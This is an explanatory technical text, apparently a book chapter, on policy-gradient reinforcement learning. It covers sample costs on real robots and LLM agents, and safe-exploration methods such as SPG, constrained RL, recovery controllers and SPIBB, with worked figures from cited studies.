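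Evaluating each trial under two policies is important for the faster rates. Cesani and colleagues cite a proof that, under a similar condition, algorithms that receive noisy gradients for only one policy at a time need on the order of ε⁻³ samples in the worst case. When the goal is a small gradient, Paczolay and colleagues prove lower limits on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples with one policy at a time and ε⁻³ with two. These limits hold in an artificial setting, in which the algorithm has no access to situations or actions and the reward may depend directly on θ. Whether they hold in ordinary reinforcement learning is an open question.

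### Constants and assumptions

The rates leave out constant factors that can be very large. Suppose rewards, scores and the rate at which scores change with θ are all at most 1, γ is 0.99, and the starting policy is 50 points below the best. The formulas in the proofs then give about 6 × 10¹³ trials for REINFORCE and 9 × 10¹² for DEF-PG to reduce the gradient to a length of 1. These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, but real tasks usually need far fewer, so the formulas don't help in planning an experiment.

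The assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. One way to establish weak gradient domination is to require, among other things, that every change in the parameters θ noticeably changes the policy's choices. Gaussian policies can meet this requirement, but their scores are generally unbounded. Softmax policies have bounded scores, but they stop meeting the requirement as they become nearly deterministic, because changing θ then has hardly any effect.

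### The experiments

The paper by Paczolay and colleagues is purely theoretical, though it mentions modest improvements over REINFORCE in experiments with earlier variance-reduced methods. Cesani and colleagues tested their algorithms on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and moving three kinds of robot. The most successful version, DEF-STORM-PG, uses the forgetting rate and never collects a large new batch after the first. The table gives the average return over the whole of training, with its standard error from five runs:

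| Task | GPOMDP | DEF-PG | N-PG-IGT | DEF-STORM-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 396 ± 35 | 417 ± 38 | 380 ± 39 | 482 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 24 ± 6 | 26 ± 5 | 26 ± 1 | 41 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 13 ± 30 | 24 ± 33 | 88 ± 23 | 106 ± 52 |
| Hopper | 202 ± 22 | 234 ± 28 | 369 ± 24 | 370 ± 90 |

DEF-STORM-PG's lead over GPOMDP is 1.5 to 2.4 times its standard error, depending on the task. No single result is decisive, but all four favor DEF-STORM-PG. DEF-PG was only slightly ahead of GPOMDP.

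The settings that worked best made little use of old estimates. DEF-STORM-PG used μ = 0.9, which keeps only a tenth of the correction from the past, whereas the theorem requires a μ that shrinks with ε². On CartPole, learning was much slower with μ = 0.5 and failed with μ = 0.1. DEF-PG likewise did better when it collected a large new batch in at least half of its updates than when it did so in a tenth of them. When the program combined μ = 0.01 with a 5% chance of a new batch, the final return averaged 9 out of a possible 500.

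The step size may be one reason. The theorem requires very short steps, but the experiments used the Adam optimiser with ordinary step sizes, so successive policies may have been too far apart for accurate corrections.

Batch size may also explain part of the advantage, since small batches often make more progress per trial. DEF-STORM-PG updated the policy after every 5 to 16 trials, while GPOMDP apparently used batches of 50 to 256. Running GPOMDP with the same small batches would separate this effect from the effect of reusing old information.

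DEF-STORM-PG came close to the maximum return on CartPole after about 1,000 trials. On HalfCheetah, training lasted for 100,000.

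## What does a trial cost on a real system, and how many can be afforded?

If each trial takes a few minutes, one robot can run a few hundred a day, which is too few for an accurate policy gradient. Most researchers who train robots therefore store the steps of every trial and reuse them for many updates. Agents built on language models can run thousands of trials at once, so researchers can collect a fresh batch for each update, at least until a single trial takes hours or calls paid services.

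### What a trial uses up

According to *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a real attempt takes time, equipment, energy and human effort. The running time is often a small part of what an attempt requires. A robot arm may plug in a connector in less than ten seconds, but then a person or machine has to restore the starting setup.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reset tasks with scripted motions where they could and by hand otherwise. When their robot learned to insert a computer's memory card, they counted the card as inserted just before its lock engaged, so that it was easy to remove. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, trained a robot to move an object between two bins, using a second policy to undo the work of the first. A failed trial can take longer to reset than a successful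 one, for example if the object has fallen off the table.

Trials also drain batteries, wear out grippers and bend the pins of connectors. Because wear changes the machine, trials a month apart may test a policy under slightly different conditions.

Measuring the outcome takes work too. A simulator can report directly whether the plug is in the socket, but a real robot needs a sensor, a human judge or a program that detects success in camera images. For the memory card and similar tasks, Luo and Xu's team trained such a program on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes to collect. Its accuracy was usually above 95%, but even a few errors matter when successes are rare. If a policy succeeds in 20 of 1,000 trials and the program misclassifies 5% of both successes and failures, the program rewards 19 successes and 49 failures. The policy may also learn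 to reach positions that the program wrongly classifies as successes.

Human attention is often the scarcest resource. If someone has to watch for dangerous movements, correct mistakes or judge outcomes, the robot can't train overnight.

### A budget for one robot

If a trial takes two minutes and the reset takes one, a robot that never stops can run 480 trials a day. A robot that needs a person present, and so runs only during an eight-hour shift, can run 160. Either halving the trial's length or eliminating the reset would let the nonstop robot run 720 trials a day.

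With a noise scale of 400, as in the earlier examples, a single gradient estimate takes this long:

| Standard | Trials | Days, nonstop | Days, one shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically 45° from the true gradient | 400 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Typically 27° from the true gradient | 1,600 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Within 90° at least 95% of the time, for any distribution of errors | 8,000 | 17 | 50 |

Small batches use trials more efficiently, but even with four trials per update and the best step size, matching the progress of 23 exact-gradient updates would take about 9,300 trials, or 19 days without a break. At $30 an hour, wages for supervision would come to about $14,000. Testing the finished policy with 100 trials would take another five hours on the robot.

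### Learning many times from each step

Fresh-batch methods use a trial for one update, or a few, and then discard it. *Replay-based actor-critic* methods keep every step in a memory called the *replay buffer*. A step consists of the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. The critic Q(s, a) learns from random samples of these steps. Each update moves its prediction of the return closer to

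r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. The old policy influenced which steps are in the buffer, but this target doesn't depend on how likely that policy was to choose a. Old steps therefore need no importance weights.

The policy, or *actor*, then learns from the critic. Back-propagation computes how Q changes with the action and how the action changes with θ, and the program adjusts θ to raise Q. This avoids the noise of multiplying scores by observed returns, but errors in the critic can move θ in the wrong direction.

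Repeated updates are useful because they carry information about a success back to earlier steps in the buffer. If the only reward comes at the end of a trial, the first update can teach the critic only about the last step. A later update uses that prediction to improve the prediction for the step before it, and so on. The robot does not have to move for any of these updates. With four updates per decision, each using 128 of the robot's own steps, the average step is used about 500 times.

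SERL, the software that Luo and Hu's team built, uses a method of this kind called RLPD. Half of each training batch comes from earlier data, such as human demonstrations, and half comes from the robot's own attempts, so examples of success remain common in training even while the robot keeps failing.

The main risk is that the critic's errors can spread, because it learns from its own predictions. The actor makes this worse by favoring actions that the critic overrates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5 and the critic's predictions have random errors of about 0.1. The highest prediction will then average about 0.65, and this excess passes into the targets for earlier steps. New trials would correct it only after the robot had tried the overrated actions. A common precaution is to train two critics and use the lower of their predictions.

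Human help can also distort the critic's estimates. If a person often takes over and finishes the task, the critic learns that the situations before the takeover lead to success, even though the policy alone would have failed. Luo and colleagues warn that long interventions of this kind can make early training unstable.

Critics can also be too pessimistic. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University study, compared two critics' predictions with the recorded returns of a successful run in which a robot laid two cable branches. After five minutes of training, an online critic that didn't learn from successful human examples was off by 0.65 on average, mostly because it undervalued the early steps. One that also learned from those examples was off by 0.14.

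### SERL and HIL-SERL

SERL reports an average of 25 to 50 minutes of training per policy. Training for each of three tasks started with 20 demonstrations. An arm learned to insert a component into a circuit board in 20 minutes and to press a cable into a clip in 31. Moving an object between bins required two policies, which took 105 minutes in total to train. These times include resets, computing and planned stops. If a trial and its reset took 20 seconds, 20 minutes would allow only 60 trials.

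The policies succeeded in all 100 tests of each task. On the circuit board, SERL's success rate was ten times that of policies that imitated 100 expert demonstrations, and on the cable it was five times as high. Researchers at the University of Washington also used SERL to train a robot to insert a peg. Training took 19 minutes, and the robot then succeeded in all 100 tests.

HIL-SERL, a system from Luo and Xu's team, adds a person who takes over with a hand controller when the robot gets stuck. It starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations. The corrections go into both the demonstration data and the robot's own buffer, and become rarer as the policy improves. The team trained robots on twelve single tasks, such as assembling parts of a shelf and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for eleven of the tasks and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt. Every policy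 succeeded in all 100 tests. Imitation policies, most of them trained with the same number of trials and similar amounts of correction, had an average success rate of about 50%.

Corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% for the memory card, zero for a car dashboard and 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Without demonstrations or corrections, it was zero for all three. The short training times therefore depend on human demonstrations and corrections as well as on reusing data.

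A policy with a perfect test score can still fail. If its true success rate is p, it passes all n independent tests with probability pⁿ. This probability is 5% when p = 0.05^(1/n), which is the lower limit given below for a perfect score. Similar calculations give the limits for scores with a few failures.

| Evaluation | Best score on one task | True rate at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
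| SERL, HIL-SERL | 100 of 100 | 97% |
| HIL-SERL, whole shelf | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| ReF-HIL | 60 of 60 | 95% |
| AutoSERL | 50 of 50 | 94% |
| UniIntervene | 19 of 20 | 78% |

These limits apply to the finished policy under the test conditions. They do not measure how often a new training run would produce an equally good policy, or how well the method would work on another task. In the ReF-HIL experiments, HIL-SERL succeeded in 0% to 17% of tests on five new tasks, while ReF-HIL, starting from the same 20 demonstrations, reached 92% to 100%. In the WorldSample experiments, HIL-SERL averaged 56%. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, but such large differences also suggest that the original results depended on the tasks and the set-up.

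### Replacing the human operator

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built AutoSERL on SERL, replacing the operator with rules based on a single demonstration. The program compares the robot's position with a section of the demonstrated path that moves forward over time. If the robot strays more than 2 cm from that section, the program guides it to the nearest point, unless that would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the target, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. This guidance ends once the robot completes a trial with fewer than ten interventions. Without this last rule, performance at opening a drawer rose at first and then declined.

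AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 tests of each task after 8 to 45 minutes of training. The table compares it with the two earlier systems, which each started from 20 demonstrations:

| Task | Minutes, AutoSERL | Minutes, HIL-SERL | SERL's successes after AutoSERL's training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB connector | 8 | 6 | 20 of 50 |
| Inserting a plug | 8 | 8 | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 of 50 |
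| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 of 50 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 of 50 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 of 50 |

The main tests did not vary the scene, so 50 successes are close to 50 repetitions of the same situation. In a separate experiment, Liu and Yu's team varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, and AutoSERL still learned more reliably than SERL. People had to label the outcomes during training, so the method did not remove all human work.

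*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns when to intervene. It predicts whether the robot's situation is improving and steps in if progress stalls for some time. It then searches its records for a similar failure and steers the robot towards a good situation that followed that failure. On five tasks, humans controlled the robot for 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL. In an hour of robot time, that is about 9 minutes of human control instead of 21.

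The reported 8.6% gain in success is a relative figure. The average rose seven percentage points, from 81% to 88%. With 20 tests per task, that is 88 successes in 100 tests instead of 81. The difference has a standard error of about five points, so it could easily be due to chance. The reduction in human control is much larger, and the team averaged it over three training runs.

Members of the same group later compared all these methods on five tasks, with 60 tests each. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, report these averages:

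| Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene again greatly reduced human control, but it no longer succeeded more often. AutoSERL still needed a person, partly because its rules follow the demonstrated path and cannot correct every mistake. In one trial, the gripper closed without catching a ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot continued without the ring.

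UniIntervene++ learns to choose between the policy, a correction towards a demonstrated path, and a task program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. Training took 29 to 131 minutes. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the team removed the task program, so some of the saving in human control depends on having a suitable program. A person must also remain available to stop dangerous movements, so the share of steps under human control understates how much attention training requires.

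### Where fresh batches remain affordable

Methods that learn only from trials of the current policy are called *on-policy*. They make sense when trials take few resources or many can run at once. Both were true of the Aibo experiment, but on-policy learning is otherwise uncommon on physical robots. In their review of systems that learned efficiently in the real world, Luo and colleagues give three examples of reusing old data, five of learning a model and one of on-policy learning.

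Language models can practise in many copies of a software environment. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes an agent that learned to do tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. Each of its 90 updates used 32 fresh attempts at each of 90 tasks, making 259,200 trials in total. The run took 42 hours on 64 graphics processors, or about 2,690 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, each trial cost about two cents. The robot in the budget above would need 540 days for the same number of trials.

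Reducing the attempts per task from 32 to 8 lowered the agent's result by 16.4 points. But it also cut the total number of trials to a quarter, so the comparison does not show whether adding attempts per task is better than adding tasks or updates.

### Agents whose trials take hours

Generating trials usually takes up most of the training time for language models. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) cites measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of training time for systems that wait for the whole batch before each update. In such systems, a few slow trials can leave most processors idle. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating one batch with a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

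Agents that use tools can take much longer. *VSearcher* (2026) trained a search agent on batches of 256 trials, each limited to 30 tool calls and two and a half hours. Trials that ran out of time counted towards the group average but not towards the update, so training did not directly discourage the choices that made them slow. Trials can need far more work when one agent directs others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites a system with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps or tool calls. At that size, eight attempts at one task could require 12,000 steps or calls.

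*KLong* (2026) considers training on complete trials infeasible for tasks that take more than 12 hours. Even if all trials in a batch ran at once, 100 updates would take at least 50 days. KLong instead stops trials early, has a judge model grade the partial work, and raises the time limit in stages. Shorter trials make updates faster and less noisy, but they may undervalue preparation that helps only after the limit.

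Paid services charge for every call. *MemBuilder* (2026), which trains models to organise records of long conversations, used 9,600 calls to a commercial model to create demonstrations. The calls cost $294, about three cents each. Practice questions cost another $70, and each training run added further charges. If every trial in a batch of 256 made 30 calls at that price, one update would cost about $230 and 100 updates would cost about $23,000.

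One way to save time is to let the agents keep working while the model learns. *Orchestration Traces* describes Agent Lightning, a system that puts finished trials in a buffer so that training doesn't have to wait for the slowest ones. But some of these trials come from a slightly older policy, so we again have to use importance weights or tolerate some bias.

Another way is to skip trials that are unlikely to be informative. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that up to 80% of prompts gave no gradient signal, mostly because the model solved them every time. These prompts usually stayed solved in the next round, so the program could skip them for a while. Because the answers were short, updates took three to five times as much computation as trials, so the team also limited each update to the attempts with the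 most contrasting rewards. With both changes, training reached similar performance 1.7 times as fast on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times as fast on longer conversations.

A failed attempt at one task can also be a useful example for another. If an agent asked to find the cheapest blue shirt finds the cheapest red one, its attempt is a good example of how to handle a request for the cheapest red shirt. *AgentHER* (2026) uses language models to relabel old attempts this way, then trains an agent on the results. Relabelling and checking 3,000 attempts cost $2.98. The paper gives a total cost of $7.18 including training, which is less than the cost of 200 new attempts at web tasks with a commercial model. However, that total includes only $4.20 for training. By the paper's own figures, training took eight processors 4.4 hours at $1.05 an hour each, which comes to $37, so the total should be about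 $40.

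## What changes when a trial can do harm?

When trials can do harm, running more of them to get a better gradient estimate also causes more accidents. The worst accidents are often so rare that most batches contain none, so an estimate from such a batch doesn't reflect them.

### Rare disasters

Suppose a policy crashes in one trial out of 1,000 and each crash costs 50,000 points, the penalty in the helicopter simulator. Crashes then lower the average return by 50 points and add a standard deviation of

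50,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1,580

A batch of 100 trials contains no crash with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and its average return is then 50 points too high. One crash makes the average 450 points too low, so no batch of this size gives an estimate close to the true value.

The gradient has the same problem. If flying faster earns slightly more reward but causes enough extra crashes to be worse overall, the estimated gradient will still point towards faster flight in about nine batches out of ten. The tenth batch will contain a crash, and its gradient will point the other way. The estimate is right on average only because that one gradient is so large. A program that gives every step the same length, as Kohl and Stone's did, would therefore take roughly nine steps towards faster flight for each step back. Capping unusually long gradients, a common precaution, has a similar effect.

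Measuring a crash rate accurately takes many crashes, even when crashes are rare. If a set of trials produces k crashes on average, the count varies by about √k, so the relative error is about 1/√k. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes. If one policy crashes once in 1,000 trials and another crashes twice, picking the safer one with 95% confidence takes about 8,100 trials of each and about 24 crashes in total.

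### The rule of three

A test without accidents limits how high the accident rate can be. If the rate is p, then n trials in a row are free of accidents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

failure rate ≤ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 such trials to rule out a rate above one in 1,000 at the same confidence. If one failure occurs in n trials, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so ruling out that rate takes about 4,700 trials.

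Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

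These calculations assume that the policy stays the same throughout the test. A car that keeps learning changes its policy with every update, so miles driven by an earlier version are evidence about the current one only if the two behave similarly.

### More trials mean more exposure

With a noise scale of 400, ensuring that the estimate lies within 90° of the true gradient took 8,000 trials in the most cautious calculation. At one crash per 1,000 trials, a single gradient estimate would mean eight crashes, which would cost $560,000 if each destroyed a $70,000 helicopter.

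Exploring less makes each trial safer, but halving the width of the exploration can quadruple the number of trials needed. If the extra risk exploration adds to each trial grows with the square of its width, exploration then causes as many crashes in total as before. Crashes that would happen even without exploration quadruple, because there are four times as many trials. Papini, Battistello and Restelli add in *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration* that it is hard to tell in advance whether the benefits of random exploration will outweigh its drawbacks in the long run.

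### Updates that do not make the policy worse

One way to limit harm is to require that no update lowers the policy's value, a property known as *monotonic improvement*. Papini and colleagues designed Safe Policy Gradient (SPG), an algorithm that meets this requirement with high probability. It chooses the step size and batch size together.

SPG needs a value for L, the limit on how fast the gradient can change. Papini and colleagues calculate one for policies they call *smoothing*, even if the world contains sudden jumps. A policy is smoothing if, in every situation, the averages of three quantities over its actions stay below fixed limits: the length of the score, its squared length, and the rate at which the score changes with θ.

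Take a Gaussian policy of width w whose preferred action is a weighted sum of the numbers describing the situation. If those numbers, as a list, have length at most M, and no single reward is larger than R, then L can be set to

L = 2M²R / (w²(1 − γ)²)

If M, R and w all equal 1, L is 200 for γ = 0.9 and 20,000 for γ = 0.99. This formula uses a later improvement by Yuan and others. The limit that Papini and colleagues first derived is nearly seven times as large for γ = 0.9 and 64 times as large for γ = 0.99.

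Now let ĝ be the gradient estimate from N trials, and suppose that its error is no longer than c/√N with probability at least 1 − δ. A step of size α along ĝ changes J by at least

α × (inner product of ĝ and the true gradient) − (L/2)α²‖ĝ‖²

If ĝ were exact, the inner product would be ‖ĝ‖². The error can reduce it by at most ‖ĝ‖c/√N, so

gain ≥ α‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − c/√N) − (L/2)α²‖ĝ‖²

When c/√N is longer than ĝ itself, this formula guarantees no improvement for any step. Otherwise, the guaranteed gain is largest at

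α = (1/L) × (1 − c/(√N‖ĝ‖))

where it equals (‖ĝ‖ − c/√N)²/(2L). Running more trials always increases this gain, so SPG maximises the guaranteed gain per trial instead. Let x be the error limit divided by the length of the estimate, c/(√N‖ĝ‖). The gain per trial is then proportional to x²(1 − x)², which is largest at x = ½. This gives

N = 4c²/‖ĝ‖²  and  α = 1/(2L)

with a guaranteed gain of ‖ĝ‖²/(8L). The step is half as long as it would be with an exact gradient, and the guaranteed gain is a quarter as large for a gradient of the same length.

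The right N depends on ĝ, which isn't known until the trials have taken place. SPG therefore keeps adding trials and recalculating ĝ until the batch is large enough. To allow for repeated checks, it limits the failure probability of the i-th check to δ/(i(i + 1)), so the total is at most δ however many checks it makes. The same method works across updates, so a user can limit the probability that any update in the run lowers J to, say, 5%. Dividing δ this way raises c only moderately, because c grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ.

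### What the guarantee costs and covers

Papini and colleagues tested SPG on a one-dimensional control problem where they could calculate J exactly. J never fell in five runs, and SPG learned faster than AdaBatch, their earlier method for Gaussian policies. SPG's steps were more than 100 times as long as AdaBatch's in most updates. Doubling SPG's steps sped up early learning but led to a lower J in the long run.

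A second test, balancing a pole on a cart, allowed the value to drop somewhat below the best level reached so far. Learning was faster when larger drops were permitted. Plain GPOMDP, with a fixed batch of 100 trials and the same step size, had no guarantee, but it showed no significant drops either. This suggests the settings were still more cautious than necessary.

Guaranteeing even a small improvement can require a very large batch. For the one-dimensional problem, with ten decisions per trial and γ = 0.9, c is about 990 for a single GPOMDP update at 95% confidence. If the estimated gradient has length 1, the batch must contain 3.9 million trials, and the guaranteed gain is 0.0006. Papini and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case constants would make SPG too conservative for most problems of interest.

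Accident penalties make this worse. SPG can only take harm into account through the reward, so the limit R must cover the largest penalty. Adding a crash penalty of 50,000 to rewards that otherwise never exceed 1 multiplies both L and c by 50,000. For a gradient of the same length, the batch becomes 2.5 billion times as large. Dividing all rewards by 50,000 doesn't help, because it also divides the gradient by 50,000.

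Monotonic improvement also permits more accidents if the policy gains enough elsewhere. Suppose a policy earns 500 points per trial before crash penalties and crashes once in 1,000 trials, for a value of 450 after penalties. A faster policy earns 600 before penalties and crashes twice in 1,000 trials, for a value of 500. SPG may move to the faster policy, even though doing so doubles the crash rate.

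The guarantee covers changes of policy but not the trials that SPG runs to choose them. A dangerous starting policy may cause many accidents before its first update. Near a peak in performance, the gradient is small, so SPG needs larger batches, which increase the exposure to harm even though there is little left to gain.

The analysis doesn't yet cover the large neural networks common in practice, or methods in which a critic's errors bias the gradient. TRPO was derived from a similar improvement bound, but it loses the guarantee because it approximates quantities that can't be calculated in practice.

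### Limits on expected harm

*Constrained* methods keep harm separate from reward. The designer sets a limit h on H(θ), the average harm per trial, and the program solves

maximise J(θ), subject to H(θ) ≤ h

If harm means the number of falls, h is an acceptable fall rate. People often find it easier to choose this rate than to decide how many points to deduct for each fall. *Lagrangian* methods turn the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable weight. They maximise J minus the weight times (H − h), raising the weight while measured harm exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm drops below the limit. Another method, CPO, picks each update so that the new policy should stay within the limit, according to the program's estimates.

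Both kinds of method estimate H from trials, so both are unreliable when accidents are rare. If the limit is one accident in 1,000 trials, a policy exactly at the limit will appear perfectly safe in 90% of batches of 100 trials and at least ten times too dangerous in the rest. The limit also applies to an average, and the program may have to exceed it many times during training to learn which actions cause harm.

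*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on three simulated walking robots, with a limit of 0.05 falls per trial. Both methods met the limit on HalfCheetah, where falls are easy to avoid. On the four-legged Ant and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog, their fall rates were up to 19 times the limit. CPO ended with 0.96 falls per trial on the Go1, and over all of training it fell more often than PPO with no limit.

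### Recovery controllers

A second controller can try to prevent falls, instead of leaving them to be penalised afterwards. The designer defines a safe region, for example by the height and tilt of the robot's body. The learning policy chooses the actions while the robot is inside this region. When the robot leaves it, a *recovery controller* takes over, tries to bring the robot back to a stable posture, and then returns control to the policy. The recovery controller may be a conventional control program or a separately trained policy. A human safety driver or robot operator has a similar role.

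Takeovers bias an ordinary gradient estimate. Suppose the policy draws its action from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but outside the safe region the recovery controller always performs action 3. Under the policy's formula, this action has a score of 3. If the program treats the action as the policy's own and the return is 100, this step adds 300 to the estimate and pushes the mean towards 3. The step should add nothing, because the controller overrides the policy there and the mean has no effect on the action.

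Subtracting a baseline does not remove the bias, because the scores need not average to zero when the recovery controller, rather than the policy, chooses the actions. Importance weights don't solve the problem either, because they require the probability density of the recovery controller's action, and a controller that always takes the same action in a given situation has no density.

### The correction in SafeExplorer

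Daneshmand and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the scores of recovery actions:

estimate = return of the whole trial × sum of the scores of decisions made by the policy

The proof follows the same steps as the one for REINFORCE. The recovery controller's choices don't depend on θ, so we can treat it as part of the environment when deriving the gradient. Rewards received during a recovery still count towards the return, so the policy can learn which of its actions make a recovery necessary.

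This estimate is unbiased for the value of the policy with the recovery controller on call, J_mix, and not for the value of the policy alone. If rewards are at most r in size, and β is the discounted share of time that the policy would spend outside the safe region on its own, the two values differ by at most

2rβ/(1 − γ)²

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1%, values can range from −100 to 100 and the limit is 20 points. At β = 1%, the limit is 200 points, the full width of that range, so it no longer restricts anything. The program can't measure β during training because it never lets the policy act alone outside the safe region.

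The proof also requires that takeover depend on the situation and not on the action the policy is about to take. A safety driver who grabs the wheel after the car drifts out of its lane meets this condition. A doctor who vetoes a proposed treatment before the patient receives it violates it, because the probability of a veto depends on θ. The program should then keep the score of the vetoed proposal, because the proposal led to the veto.

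SafeExplorer builds the corrected estimate into PPO and makes three other changes:

- The safe region starts small and grows during training.
- The critic learns the value of a takeover from how the recovery ended.
- The policy imitates recovery actions, but only those from successful recoveries.

PPO's usual approximations and the imitation step introduce some bias again, so the complete algorithm is not unbiased.

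### Falls during training

Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with PPO, the two constrained methods, and adaptations of two earlier recovery methods, Recovery RL and Safe Legged. The table gives the average number of falls over the whole of training, from ten runs:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
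| Safe Legged | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

On HalfCheetah, the constrained methods fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer but earned less reward. On Ant, CPO also fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer, but it scored 1,153 points compared with SafeExplorer's 2,698. PPO-Lagrangian scored 1,530 on Ant.

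SafeExplorer succeeded only partly because it corrected the bias. A version that treated recovery actions as the policy's own had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as SafeExplorer, though its reward was competitive or higher on HalfCheetah and the Go1. A version with the corrected gradient but neither the new critic targets nor the imitation step had the lowest reward of all versions on HalfCheetah. On Ant, where about 9% of recoveries ended in a fall, selective imitation mattered most. SafeExplorer reached the target reward there in all ten runs, while versions without selective imitation did so in two at most.

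Imitation can also make a policy less dependent on its recovery controller. With the controller switched off after training, SafeExplorer's Ant policy still earned 3,124 points. It fell 90 times during the evaluation, compared with 939 times for PPO's policy. The Go1 policy did worse without the controller than with it.

The table leaves out the falls that occurred while the recovery controllers themselves were learning. If we count all of those falls against a single training run, the reduction relative to PPO shrinks from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on the Go1. On Ant, the total rises from 866 falls to about 18,800. Reusing a controller for several training runs spreads the extra falls across them.

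A bad enough recovery controller is worse than none. On Walker2D, a two-legged simulated robot, poor controllers led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO and prevented the policy from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before using it in training. Their results all come from simulation, and even 830 falls would be a lot for a physical robot.

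### Learning from records

Researchers can use records of an existing policy to look for a better one without running new trials. *Safe policy improvement* tries to ensure that the new policy is at least about as good as the old one before anybody uses it. This is especially valuable when mistakes take a long time to show. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment can take years to appear.

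The simplest approach is to build a model by counting. For every combination of situation and action, the program records the average reward and how often each next situation followed. It then looks for the policy that does best in this model. But an action recorded only once or twice may look excellent by luck, and the search will favour such actions.

If every combination appears often enough in the records, the best policy in the model is safe. For a problem with S situations and A actions, a sufficient number of observations of each combination is

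8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)

Here V is the largest possible size of a return, ζ is the loss we are willing to accept, and δ is the probability we allow of a larger loss. With 25 situations, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 8 million observations of each of the 100 combinations of situation and action.

SPIBB, a method from Laroche and colleagues, avoids having to meet this requirement everywhere. It sets a minimum number of observations for each combination of state and action. If a combination has fewer, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the old policy did. The new policy may change the probabilities only for the other combinations.

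Suppose a hospital gives patients with a certain condition drug A 50% of the time, drug B 30% and drug C 20%. Its records include many patients who took A or B but only three who took C. SPIBB keeps C at 20%, even if all three patients on C recovered, and gives the other 80% of patients whichever of A and B has the better predicted outcome. A variant can reduce the use of C but not increase it. It has no safety guarantee, but it did better in most experiments.

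SPIBB needs records that describe each situation well enough. If doctors give B mainly to sicker patients and the records don't show who was sicker, B will look worse than it is, no matter how many patients the records cover.

Laroche and colleagues ran a test on a 5 × 5 grid, where a simulated agent had to reach the opposite corner but sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The old policy had a value of 0.4, and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times, generating new records and training on them each time. Choosing the best policy in the model improved the average result but fairly often produced a disastrous policy. With the SPIBB variant, the worst 1% of runs still averaged above the old policy's value.

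"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) also tested a neural network version of its method on a simulated helicopter that had to fly to a target area. Exact situations never recur there, so the program counts similar ones. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded decisions, an ordinary deep Q-network (a neural network that learns the value of each action) did worse on average than the policy it was meant to improve. SPIBB improved the average over all runs and, with a minimum count of eight or more, the average over the worst 10% of runs.

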